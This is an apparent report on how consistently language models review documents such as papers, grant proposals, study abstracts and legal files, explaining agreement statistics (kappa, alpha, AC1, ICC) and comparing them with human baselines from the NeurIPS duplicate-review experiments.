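# Test-retest and inter-rater reliability of language models as document reviewers

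## What it means for a reviewer to be reliable

A reviewer is reliable to the degree that repeated reviews of the same document give the same result. Psychologists began measuring reliability in the early twentieth century, and researchers in education and medicine adopted their methods to study graders and clinicians. The same methods apply to language models, which now do a good deal of reviewing. The companies that sell these models, and some researchers, say the models review more consistently than people do. Whether that is true depends on what changes between one review and the next.

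### The review tasks

In peer review, specialists read a paper and advise a journal or conference whether to publish it, usually with a score and written comments. The largest official use of a model as a reviewer so far was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in the full review phase in less than a day. The organisers had it write comments without scores or recommendations, and it did not replace any human reviewer. Unofficial use is also common. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a survey at ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, in which 22.5% of the reviewers under a total ban on language models said they had used one anyway.

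Grant review works in much the same way, except that a funder's panel typically ranks proposals by score and pays for them in order until the money runs out, so half a point can decide whether a project is funded. Essay markers grade each script against a written scheme. Medical researchers writing a systematic review, a summary of all the studies on one question, have two tasks that a model might take over. They screen titles and abstracts, often thousands, marking each "include" or "exclude", and then rate the quality of the studies they kept, for instance as having a low or high risk of bias. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over documents the other side has requested. Lawyers sort emails and files, sometimes millions, into those that answer the request ("responsive") and those that do not, and hold back the "privileged" ones, chiefly confidential exchanges between lawyer and client.

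The verdict may therefore be a number, a rank, a label or several pages of criticism, and the documents vary just as much. Many studies of LLM judges (language models that score or compare texts) use answers of a few sentences, so their results may not apply to a forty-page proposal.

### How a model produces a review

A model review starts with a document in a form that the model can process. At AAAI-26, software converted each PDF to marked-up text and supplied both versions. The user adds instructions that specify the criteria, scale and answer format. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This cycle repeats until the review is complete, and a script then extracts the score or label.

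That last step can fail. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers against checklists of ten points. Thirty outputs did not yield ten clean verdicts, and all of them came from three questions. Any reliability figure for the remaining 180 leaves out the answers that were hardest to get clean verdicts for.

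Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. If a token has probability $p$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ the software draws it with a probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$. Suppose a model is about to write its score, with a 60% probability of a 6, 30% of a 7 and 10% of a 5. At temperature 1, four runs in ten will produce a score other than 6. At 0.3, the three probabilities become roughly 91%, 9% and well under 1%. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

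A low temperature makes each draw more consistent, but a written review takes hundreds or thousands of draws, and each one affects those after it. If one run opens with the paper's small sample and another with its clever design, the two may have quite different probabilities of giving a 6. In practice, scores can be unstable even at low temperatures. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on rating papers from their abstracts alone at temperature 0.3. The intraclass correlation for a single rating, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between documents, was 0.417, so more than half of the variation was noise between runs.

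Larger systems have more points where two runs can diverge. The AAAI-26 system reviewed a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, and each stage received the results of all the earlier ones. It could run code and search the web. After these stages, it drafted a review, critiqued the draft and revised it into the final text.

In this report, a run is one of several independent calls to a model with the same document, instructions and settings. A configuration is one combination of model version, instructions and sampling settings.

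### True score and error

Classical test theory, the oldest formal account of reliability, treats every observed score $x$ as the sum of a true score $\tau$ and an error $\varepsilon$:

$$x = \tau + \varepsilon$$

The name "true score" is misleading. Lee and Harris (2025) explain in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that a true score is the average of the observed scores over repeated measurements, and nothing in the definition makes it the right score. If a model's scores for a weak paper average 8 over many runs, then 8 is that paper's true score under that configuration.

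Errors, on this definition, average out to zero. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that the true scores account for:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{\sigma_\tau^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

A reliability figure always describes a reviewer on a particular set of documents. If a marker's errors have a variance of 1, reliability is 0.75 on essays whose true scores have a variance of 3. With the same error variance, it drops to 0.33 on essays of nearly equal quality, whose true scores have a variance of 0.5. In a simulation by Zhu that held a judge's error rate at 4.72%, a widely used coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the short answers differed in quality.

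Nobody can observe a true score, so researchers measure twice and correlate the results. Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, explains that this method assumes the true scores stay the same and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated. If the true scores drift, the correlation is too low. For example, a measure with a reliability of 0.9 gives a retest correlation of only 0.72 when the true scores on the two occasions correlate at 0.8. If the errors are related, the correlation is too high, as when a teacher remembers giving an essay a 6 and gives it a 6 again.

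Models meet these assumptions better than people do. A fixed model version does not learn between runs, and a fresh call has no memory of the last one. But suppose the conversion from PDF garbles a table in the same way every time, and the model marks the paper down for it in every run. Because the penalty never varies, it counts as part of the true score by the definition above, and rerunning the model will not reveal it.

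### Three kinds of reliability

Test-retest reliability, which many authors call intra-rater reliability, is how closely a reviewer agrees with itself when it reviews the same document again. For example, in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), each model scored the same 165 whole assignments from three English universities five times under identical settings. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) applies the same definition to models that judge short texts.

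Alternate-form reliability is agreement between two versions of an instrument that are meant to measure the same thing. Traub and Rowley (1991) illustrate it with two mathematics tests, designed to be equally difficult, that 199 eighth-grade students took. Many students scored about the same on both, but one went from 5 to 16 and another from 27 to 16. For a model reviewer, two differently worded sets of instructions for the same judgement are alternate forms.

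Inter-rater reliability is agreement between different reviewers of the same documents. It depends partly on severity, a reviewer's general tendency to score lower than others do. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2024) gives an example in which two experts classified 33 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal, suspicious or pathological. The experts agreed on 23, and in the other ten the same expert always chose the more serious category. Models also differ in severity. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026), three models scored 996 short science answers from 0 to 4. Their scores correlated at about 0.9, but their averages ranged from 1.99 to 2.16. Reviewers who rank documents almost identically can still disagree about which ones meet a fixed pass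 mark.

### Reliability and validity

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure, and a reviewer can be consistent without it. For example, a reviewer that gives every paper a 6 will give the same scores next year and in any order, but those scores are useless because they carry no information about the papers.

Vanbelle and colleagues distinguish agreement, which means that repeated ratings lie close together, from reliability in a stricter sense, which is the ability to tell objects apart despite error. The reviewer with the 6s has perfect agreement but cannot tell objects apart. Both variances in the formula above are then zero, so the ratio is undefined. This happened in one condition of *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), a study with short vignettes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a 7 on every item in all 210 trials, so the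 reliability coefficient could not be calculated.

Less extreme cases are harder to spot. The three models in Zhao and Li's study gave nearly the same scores on every run, with intraclass correlations between 0.94 and 0.98 for a single run. With a pass mark of 3, they still differed from the official right-or-wrong labels on about one answer in six, which rerunning them would not have revealed. Lee and Harris point out that a consistent bias lowers validity but does not affect reliability. If the size of the bias varies between documents, it can even raise the reliability coefficient, because it adds to the variation in true scores.

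Good reviews don't prove that a reviewer is reliable. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews of journal articles were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Yet two AI reviews of the same article might both be excellent and still recommend opposite decisions. At most one of those recommendations can be correct, so poor reliability limits how valid the recommendations can be.

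### One claim, five questions

Tredennick, whose company sells AI for e-discovery (the sorting of electronic documents for litigation), praised the technology's "unwavering consistency" in *Five Reasons Why Your Best Document Reviewer Isn't Human Anymore* (January 2026). Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *APRES*, a Meta paper on scoring and revising scientific articles, that committees of models are more consistent than human committees.

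"Consistent" can mean several things. Lee and Harris note that no definition of a repeated measurement is universally correct, because the investigator decides which conditions may vary, and whatever varies becomes a source of error. For a model reviewer, five conditions matter most.

| Does the verdict survive… | What changes | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| a rerun? | Nothing that the user controls | One person reviews the same document again, after enough time to forget the first verdict |
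| a rewording? | The phrasing of the instructions or the document, but not the meaning | One person works from two phrasings of the same guidelines or text |
| a reordering? | The order of documents, options or criteria | One person goes through the same material in a different order |
| a version change? | The release of the model | One person some years and some training later, or a successor in the same post |
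| a change of reviewer? | The model, for a different one | Two people review the same documents independently |

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Zhu warns against treating agreement across repeated runs of one prompt as evidence that the prompt's wording does not matter. Those runs measure only sampling noise. A user who sets the temperature to zero may remove most of that noise and still get a different verdict after replacing a word in the instructions with a synonym.

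The same confusion affects Tredennick's argument that a thousand copies of a model are a thousand identical reviewers, so checking one copy's work validates them all. At best, this argument addresses whether reruns agree. Identical copies would also share every mistake, and a flaw in the instructions would affect all million documents.

Each question needs its own human baseline. Two people who read the same paper differ in training, taste and severity, but reruns of one model do not, so comparing agreement between reruns with agreement between two people strongly favors the model. *APRES* partly has this problem, because it compares both reruns of single models and pairs of different models with the rate at which two separate human committees disagreed. A fair baseline for reruns is how often a person agrees with their own earlier verdict, but that figure is often missing. Haldar and Hockenmaier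 found no such data for the human ratings in existing benchmarks of generated text, although researchers on essay grading and clinical diagnosis routinely report it.

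## Measuring agreement: percentages, kappa and intraclass correlation

The right statistic depends on whether the verdict is a label or a numerical score. For labels such as "include" and "exclude", researchers count how often two verdicts match and then correct for the matches expected by chance. For numerical scores, they compare the scoring errors with the real differences between documents. The formulas are the same whether the raters are two people, two models or two runs of one model.

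### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two reviewers screen 1,000 abstracts for a systematic review. Each includes 50, and 30 of those are the same abstracts.

| | B includes | B excludes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A includes | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A excludes | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of documents that get the same label from both reviewers. Here it is (30 + 930) / 1,000, or 96%. Two reviewers who never read the abstracts could come close to that. If each had picked 50 at random to include, both would include a given abstract 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both would exclude it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so they would agree on 90.5% of the abstracts.

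Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the agreement beyond that level, as a fraction of the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{Ak}\,p_{Bk}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $p_{Ak}$ and $p_{Bk}$ are the shares of documents to which A and B give label $k$. For the two screeners, kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58, which is a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more than expected by chance, and a negative value means they agreed less.

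Correcting for chance agreement also matters when the raters are models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 LLM judges with people on a benchmark of paired chatbot answers. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge, though part of the gap may come from leaving ties out of the raw figure.

Many other coefficients use the formula above. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, explains that they differ mainly in how they define chance agreement.

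### Partial credit for near misses

Kappa in its original form counts a 6 against a 7 as a full disagreement, no better than a 6 against a 1. In 1968 Cohen published weighted kappa, which gives near misses partial credit. The usual weight for a pair of ratings $x_k$ and $x_l$ is

$$w_{kl} = 1 - \left(\frac{|x_k - x_l|}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}\right)^a$$

with $a = 1$ for linear weights and $a = 2$ for quadratic ones. The researcher multiplies each cell of the table by its weight, both in the observed agreement and in the chance agreement, and puts the results into the same formula.

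Quadratic weights give more credit for partial agreement than linear weights do. On a scale from 1 to 10, a 6 against a 7 gets 0.89 of full credit with linear weights and 0.99 with quadratic ones. Suppose two reviewers rate the risk of bias in 100 studies as low, moderate or high, and each uses the labels 40, 30 and 30 times. They agree on 76 studies, are one step apart on 20 and two steps apart on 4. Their kappa is 0.64 without weights, 0.69 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which weights it used.

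### More than two raters

A model can easily review a document five or ten times, which calls for a coefficient that handles many ratings. Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, works with pairs. If $r$ raters label document $i$ and $r_{ik}$ of them choose label $k$, the share of pairs that agree on that document is

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_k r_{ik}(r_{ik} - 1)}{r(r - 1)}$$

When four of five runs include an abstract, for example, six of the ten pairs of runs agree, so $P_i$ is 0.6. Observed agreement is the average of $P_i$ over all documents. Chance agreement is $\sum_k \pi_k^2$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of ratings, pooled across raters, that went to label $k$.

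With two raters, Fleiss' kappa reduces to Scott's pi, an older coefficient, rather than to Cohen's kappa. Both Fleiss' kappa and Scott's pi pool the raters' labels to estimate chance agreement. Pooling suits reruns of a model well because every run has the same labelling tendencies.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same document, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings in the whole pool, regardless of document. For the two screeners, $D_o$ is 4% and $D_e$ is about 9.5%, so alpha is 0.58, the same as kappa to two decimals.

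The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For labels, any mismatch counts as 1. For scores, researchers usually use the squared difference. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which four observers rate twelve items from 1 to 5. For the same ratings, alpha is 0.74 if they are treated as unordered labels, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as scores on an evenly spaced scale.

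Alpha also allows for missing ratings, as long as a document has at least two. When Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, deleted half the ratings at random from simulated data, alpha stayed within 1% of its true value. Fleiss' kappa, which they could calculate only by dropping every document with a missing rating, was off by more than 20%.

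But those deletions were random, while a model's failures may cluster on a few hard questions, as they did in Zhu's study. Alpha cannot correct for this clustering.

### The rare-label problem

Now suppose the two screeners work on a different pile, in which each includes 500 of the 1,000 abstracts. They again disagree on 40, so agreement is still 96%. Chance agreement falls to 50%, so kappa rises from 0.58 to 0.92.

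The statistician Kilem Gwet considers that jump a defect. In the main example of Gwet (2008), *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, two raters sort 125 people by whether they have some trait. Both raters answer yes for 118 people and disagree on the other seven. They agree 94.4% of the time, yet Scott's pi is −0.03, slightly worse than chance.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, rests on a different account of luck. A rater knows the right label for most documents and tosses a fair coin for the rest. Two raters can agree by luck only when at least one of them is tossing the coin, and then they do so half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from the labels as $4\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of documents that the raters include. This estimate is 1 when the labels split evenly and close to 0 when one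 label is rare. Half of it is the chance agreement:

$$p_e = 2\pi(1 - \pi)$$

With $\pi$ at 0.05, chance agreement is only 9.5%, and AC1 is (0.96 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.96.

| Statistic | 5% included | 50% included |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The choice of coefficient matters only when the labels are uneven. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, gives a table with 75% agreement and nearly even labels, for which kappa, pi, alpha and AC1 are all between 0.50 and 0.51.

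The best argument for AC1 is that kappa can fall even when the reviewers' skill has not changed. Suppose two screeners each judge 98% of both eligible and ineligible abstracts correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on about 96% of abstracts, whatever proportion is eligible. By Gwet's algebra, their kappa is 0.92 if half the abstracts are eligible. If only 3% are, each screener will include about 5% of the abstracts, and their kappa will be 0.58. The chapter adds that Cohen's $p_e$ is a probability of agreement only if the raters' verdicts are independent, which they are not when both raters have read the same abstracts. Most of the 930 shared exclusions were probably easy calls that both screeners made for good reasons, but kappa corrects for chance as if luck could account for nearly all of them.

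Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object that $2\pi(1-\pi)$, which AC1 treats as the probability of chance agreement, is the probability that two independent raters who use a label equally often disagree. For the screeners, it is the 9.5% left over from Cohen's 90.5%. As a label gets rarer, this figure shrinks and AC1 rises, although agreement by luck has become more likely. In one of their examples, two raters each say yes 90% of the time and overlap as little as possible, which still leaves them agreeing on 80% of cases. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. They also reject Gwet's proof that AC1 is less biased than kappa, because Gwet measures bias against a "true" value that he defined within the coin-tossing model.

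Their objection is serious for screening. Two reviewers who picked their 50 abstracts at random would have an AC1 of about 0.90, and two who picked no abstracts in common would still have 0.89. A reader who doesn't know these baselines would see little difference between either value and an AC1 of 0.96.

Equally skilled screeners also make less dependable inclusions when fewer abstracts are eligible, which weakens the equal-skill argument. About 2% of each screener's inclusions are mistakes when half the abstracts are eligible, compared with about 40% when 3% are eligible, because a small error rate across many ineligible abstracts produces many false inclusions. Kappa reflects this difference, and since the purpose of screening is to find the few eligible studies, it is the better guide here. A low kappa still doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless. The raw counts are more informative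 than any coefficient: of the 70 abstracts that at least one screener included, both included 30.

For more than two labels, chance agreement in AC1 is $\frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$, where $q$ is the number of labels. AC2 is the version for ordered scales. It uses the same weights as weighted kappa, and its chance agreement is

$$p_e = \frac{\sum_{k,l} w_{kl}}{q(q-1)} \sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

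Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend AC2 for skewed ratings. They compared six models, all now several generations old, with human raters who scored short texts (legal search results and generated answers) from 1 to 4. GPT-4o matched the human rating 56% of the time, with a kappa of 0.35, an alpha of 0.70 and a quadratic-weighted AC2 of 0.78. Much of that spread arises because plain kappa gives no partial credit for near misses. A vendor could accurately report whichever of these figures it preferred. The choice of statistic also affects which judge looks better. Claude Opus 3 and Mistral tied on kappa at 0.21, but quadratic-weighted AC2 was 0.48 for Claude Opus 3 and 0.70 for Mistral.

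### Scores and the intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, the standard measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Suppose several raters score the same documents. The score that rater $j$ gives document $i$ has four parts:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + d_i + s_j + e_{ij}$$

Each score is the sum of the overall average ($\mu$), how far the document lies above or below it ($d_i$), how lenient or severe the rater is ($s_j$), and an error specific to that score ($e_{ij}$). Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe every ICC as the variance of interest divided by the sum of that variance and the unwanted variance. Here the variance of interest is the variance between documents, $\sigma_d^2$. Two choices determine which variance counts as unwanted.

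| | Consistency | Absolute agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Single rating | $\dfrac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2}$ | $\dfrac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}$ |
| Average of $k$ ratings | $\dfrac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2/k}$ | $\dfrac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2 + (\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2)/k}$ |

Consistency forms of the intraclass correlation ignore differences in severity between reviewers, while agreement forms count them as error. The right form depends on the decision, and *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* distinguishes decisions based on rankings from those based on cut-offs. A funder that pays for the top 20 proposals can tolerate a severe reviewer who scored all of them, but an examiner with a fixed pass mark cannot, because severity can change who passes. Generalizability theory extends this distinction to several sources of error at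 once, with a generalizability coefficient for rankings and a dependability coefficient for absolute scores.

Averaging reduces error, so the ICC for an average of several ratings is always at least as high as the ICC for a single rating. When GPT-4o-mini rated papers from their abstracts, the ICC for a single rating was 0.417. The ICC for the average of five runs would be about 0.78, but only the lower figure applies to a user who runs the model once.

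For reruns of one configuration, severity drops out, because no run is systematically harsher than another. The consistency and agreement forms then measure the same thing, and researchers can estimate it with the oldest version of the ICC:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

$MS_W$ is the variance of each document's $k$ scores, averaged over documents, and $MS_B$ is $k$ times the variance of the documents' average scores. Liljequist and colleagues advise calculating this version alongside the single-rating consistency and agreement forms. If all three are nearly equal, the raters do not differ in severity. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, they do differ, and the write-up should include both figures.

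### Why bunched scores lower the ICC

Suppose a model's scores for one paper vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If its average scores for different papers have a standard deviation of 2, the ICC is 4 / (4 + 0.25), or about 0.94. A second model is just as noisy, but it gives nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, so its averages have a standard deviation of 0.5. Its ICC is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.50.

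The two models' scores vary by the same number of points between runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two runs of either model on the same paper will be within one point of each other about 84% of the time. But the first model distinguishes between papers more reliably. If each model scores two randomly chosen papers in two separate runs, the first will put them in the same order both times in about 89% of cases and the second in about 67%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

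An author can rightly call the second model reliable, because a paper that it scores 6 today will get a 6 or 7 tomorrow. But half of the variation in its scores is noise, which matters to a programme chair who has to rank 500 papers with it. A study of reruns should therefore give the standard deviation in points as well as the ICC.

A model's ICC falls when it uses only a small part of the scale and its errors stay the same size. If the second model's noise shrank along with its range, to a standard deviation of 0.125, its ICC would be 0.94 again.

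The rare-label problem is the same effect in another form. If "include" is coded as 1 and "exclude" as 0, the screeners' 40 disagreements amount to an error variance of 0.02 in both piles. The total variance of the labels is 0.0475 when 5% of abstracts are included and 0.25 when half are. Subtracting the ratio of error variance to total variance from 1 gives 0.58 for the first pile and 0.92 for the second, which are the two kappas. The formulas in *krippendorffsalpha*, a paper on software for computing alpha, show that alpha with squared differences has the same structure. Kappa, alpha and the ICC all compare errors with the variation among the documents, so all three fall when the documents vary little.

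### What correlation leaves out

Many studies report the Pearson correlation between two raters' scores, which measures how closely the points on a scatter plot follow a straight line. It is 1 whenever the points lie exactly on a rising line, even if the raters' scores differ. Suppose one reviewer gives five papers a 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and a more severe one gives the same papers a 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The correlation and the consistency ICC are both 1, but the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.56. With a pass mark of 6, the first reviewer passes three papers and the second passes one.

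Correlation also ignores differences in how much of the scale each reviewer uses. If the second reviewer gave 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7, the correlation would still be 1, but the consistency ICC would drop to 0.80. Rank correlations such as Spearman's ignore even more, since they use only the order of the documents.

### Where the verbal labels come from

Papers often translate a coefficient into a word. On the most popular scale, from a 1977 article by Landis and Koch, a kappa above 0.2 is "fair", above 0.4 "moderate", above 0.6 "substantial" and above 0.8 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch did not derive these limits from the consequences of disagreement. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged the limits were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guideline.

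Scales for interpreting the ICC conflict. *Scoring reading parameters*, a study of eye charts, follows guidelines by Koo and Li in which an ICC below 0.5 is "poor" and one between 0.75 and 0.9 is "good". *Housing Stakeholder Preferences for the “Soft” Features of Sustainable and Healthy Housing* uses a scale on which 0.45 is "fair" and 0.76 is "excellent".

Changing the coefficient can also change the label used to describe agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports that two clinicians' agreement on a personality disorder diagnosis was "moderate" by kappa (0.57) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.76). The two screeners' agreement would go from "moderate" to "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke argue against applying the Landis and Koch labels to AC1 at all, because Landis and Koch wrote them for kappa and AC1 is usually higher.

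Even for kappa, no single set of cutoffs suits every purpose. A value of 0.65 might be fine for sorting papers into sessions but unacceptable for withholding privileged emails from a court. Kappa also depends on how common each label is, so the same reviewers can reach "moderate" agreement on one set of documents and "almost perfect" agreement on another. A better threshold is based on the decision, for instance on how many eligible studies a screening team can tolerate missing.

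### Confidence intervals

Every coefficient comes from a sample of documents, and a confidence interval shows how much the value might vary from one sample to another. The usual way to get one is the bootstrap, which Zapf and colleagues describe for agreement data. A program draws $N$ documents at random with replacement from the original $N$, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each document keeps all of its ratings. The program calculates the coefficient for this new set and repeats the process, typically 1,000 times. The 95% confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

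The program should draw whole documents because ratings of the same document are not independent. Ten runs on each of 100 papers produce 1,000 scores, but a hard paper will be hard in all ten runs. Drawing scores one by one would treat them as if they came from 1,000 different papers, which would make the interval far too narrow. For the same reason, the program should draw whole groups when documents come in groups, such as emails from one thread.

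Zapf and colleagues tested the alternatives on simulated data. Krippendorff's proposed method for alpha draws pairs of ratings without regard to which ones belong together. With 100 items, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. The textbook formula for Fleiss' kappa also did badly, because its standard error is valid only for testing whether the true value is zero. Intervals based on drawing whole documents contained the true value close to 95% of the time, especially with 200 items.

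Rare labels make the interval much wider. For the screeners with 50 inclusions each, it runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.70 even with 1,000 abstracts, because nearly all the information about inclusions comes from the 70 abstracts that at least one of them included. It runs from about 0.90 to 0.94 in the balanced pile. Gwet therefore proposed giving a coefficient the highest verbal label that it reaches with 95% probability, and Klein sets out the procedure in detail. The screeners' kappa of 0.58 counts as "moderate" under that rule with 1,000 abstracts, but the same kappa from 100 abstracts would count only as "fair".

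Small samples are a particular problem when people have to supply the comparison ratings, since expert time is expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well LLM judges agree with people on generated text when only some items have human scores. It looks for a subset to score on which the judge's agreement with other models matches its agreement with them over the full set, rather than choosing items at random. This cut the average estimation error by 18.7%. The method assumes that the judge's agreement with other models is a good guide to its agreement with people, and it does not provide an interval for the estimate.

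Resampling documents measures only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of documents. If a study compares three models, its interval describes how those three would agree on other documents, but a fourth model might behave differently. Klein describes another method, also from Gwet, that leaves out one rater at a time and measures how much the coefficient changes. This method needs at least three raters, so a study of two models has no comparable way to estimate how well its result would apply to other models.

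## How consistent human reviewers are

Two qualified people who independently review the same paper or grant proposal often reach different verdicts. Most of the evidence comes from peer review, because conferences and funders keep review scores and have sometimes sent the same document to two separate groups of reviewers. The agreement rates between human reviewers can serve as a baseline for agreement between different models, but not between repeated runs of one model.

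### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice run part of its review process in duplicate. In 2014 the programme chairs picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and randomly divided the reviewers into two committees. Each committee gave every chosen paper at least three reviews and made its own decision (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The 2021 chairs did much the same on a larger scale (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Their reviewers did not know that a second copy of the paper existed.

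| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement between random committees | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In 2021 the committees accepted 206 of the first copies and 195 of the second, or 23.4% and 22.1%. Committees that accepted the same numbers at random would both accept 5.2% of the papers and both reject 59.7%, so they would disagree on 35.1%. The actual committees disagreed on 23.0%, about a third less, and kappa is this proportional reduction. The 2014 kappa is imprecise because it is based on so few papers. Its 95% interval is roughly 0.16 to 0.50, compared with about 0.27 to 0.42 for 2021.

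The 2021 figure slightly overstates agreement. Authors withdrew 118 of the papers after seeing their first reviews, and the table counts these as agreements although no committee decided on them. Without them, disagreement rises to 26.6% and kappa falls to 0.31.

One committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, compared with about three quarters if both had decided at random. Agreement was much worse on finer distinctions. In 2021 the committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or special mention, with only three in common (kappa 0.08). They also flagged 23 and 22 papers for an ethics review, again with three in common. The ethics flags are an example of the rare-label problem, with raw agreement of 96% but a kappa of 0.11.

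Many of the split decisions concerned papers near the cutoff. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed both sets of reviews to the area chairs, who oversee reviewers and recommend decisions, and got responses on 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right. Some splits arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions.

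### How noisy is a single review?

A committee averages several reviews, so its consistency says little directly about one reviewer. The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two. If $r$ is the reliability of a single review, the reliability of the average of $k$ reviews is

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

In 2014, the average scores from the two committees correlated at 0.55. With three reviews per committee, that implies a reliability of about 0.29 for a single review.

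Cortes and Lawrence get a higher figure by another method. They split the variance of about 6,000 scores into a part that reviewers of the same paper share (1.28), differences in reviewers' severity (0.24) and opinion particular to one reviewer (1.27). With severity removed, reviewers share about half of the variance. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55, but that correlation is between averages, while the half is for single reviews. If single reviews had a reliability of 0.50, averages of three would correlate at 0.75. Their simulation also predicts more agreement than they observed. With half of the variance subjective, it predicts that a second committee would accept about 63% of the papers the first accepted. They observed about 50%, although the sample is too small to rule out 63%.

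Reviewers on one committee plausibly agree more with each other than with an independent committee because they read each other's comments and adjust their scores. The 2021 data support this explanation. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, so weeks of discussion barely brought the committees closer.

This distinction also reconciles two recent studies of ICLR, another large machine learning conference, which publishes its reviews. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025 to estimate what a duplicate experiment would have found. It modeled each reviewer's score as the paper's hidden quality plus an error, rounded to a step on the rating scale. Huang used the fitted model to simulate two new sets of reviews for each paper, then applied a rule fitted to ICLR's real decisions to each set. The two simulated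 committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years.

Huang also tested the method against the NeurIPS experiment of 2021. With four reviewers per paper, the simulation gave 21.9% disagreement (kappa 0.43) on papers that reached a decision, compared with 26.6% (kappa 0.31) in the real experiment. Adding some randomness to the final decision raised the simulated disagreement to 25.7%. But the test cannot detect every error, since a version with much noisier reviewers also matched the NeurIPS result.

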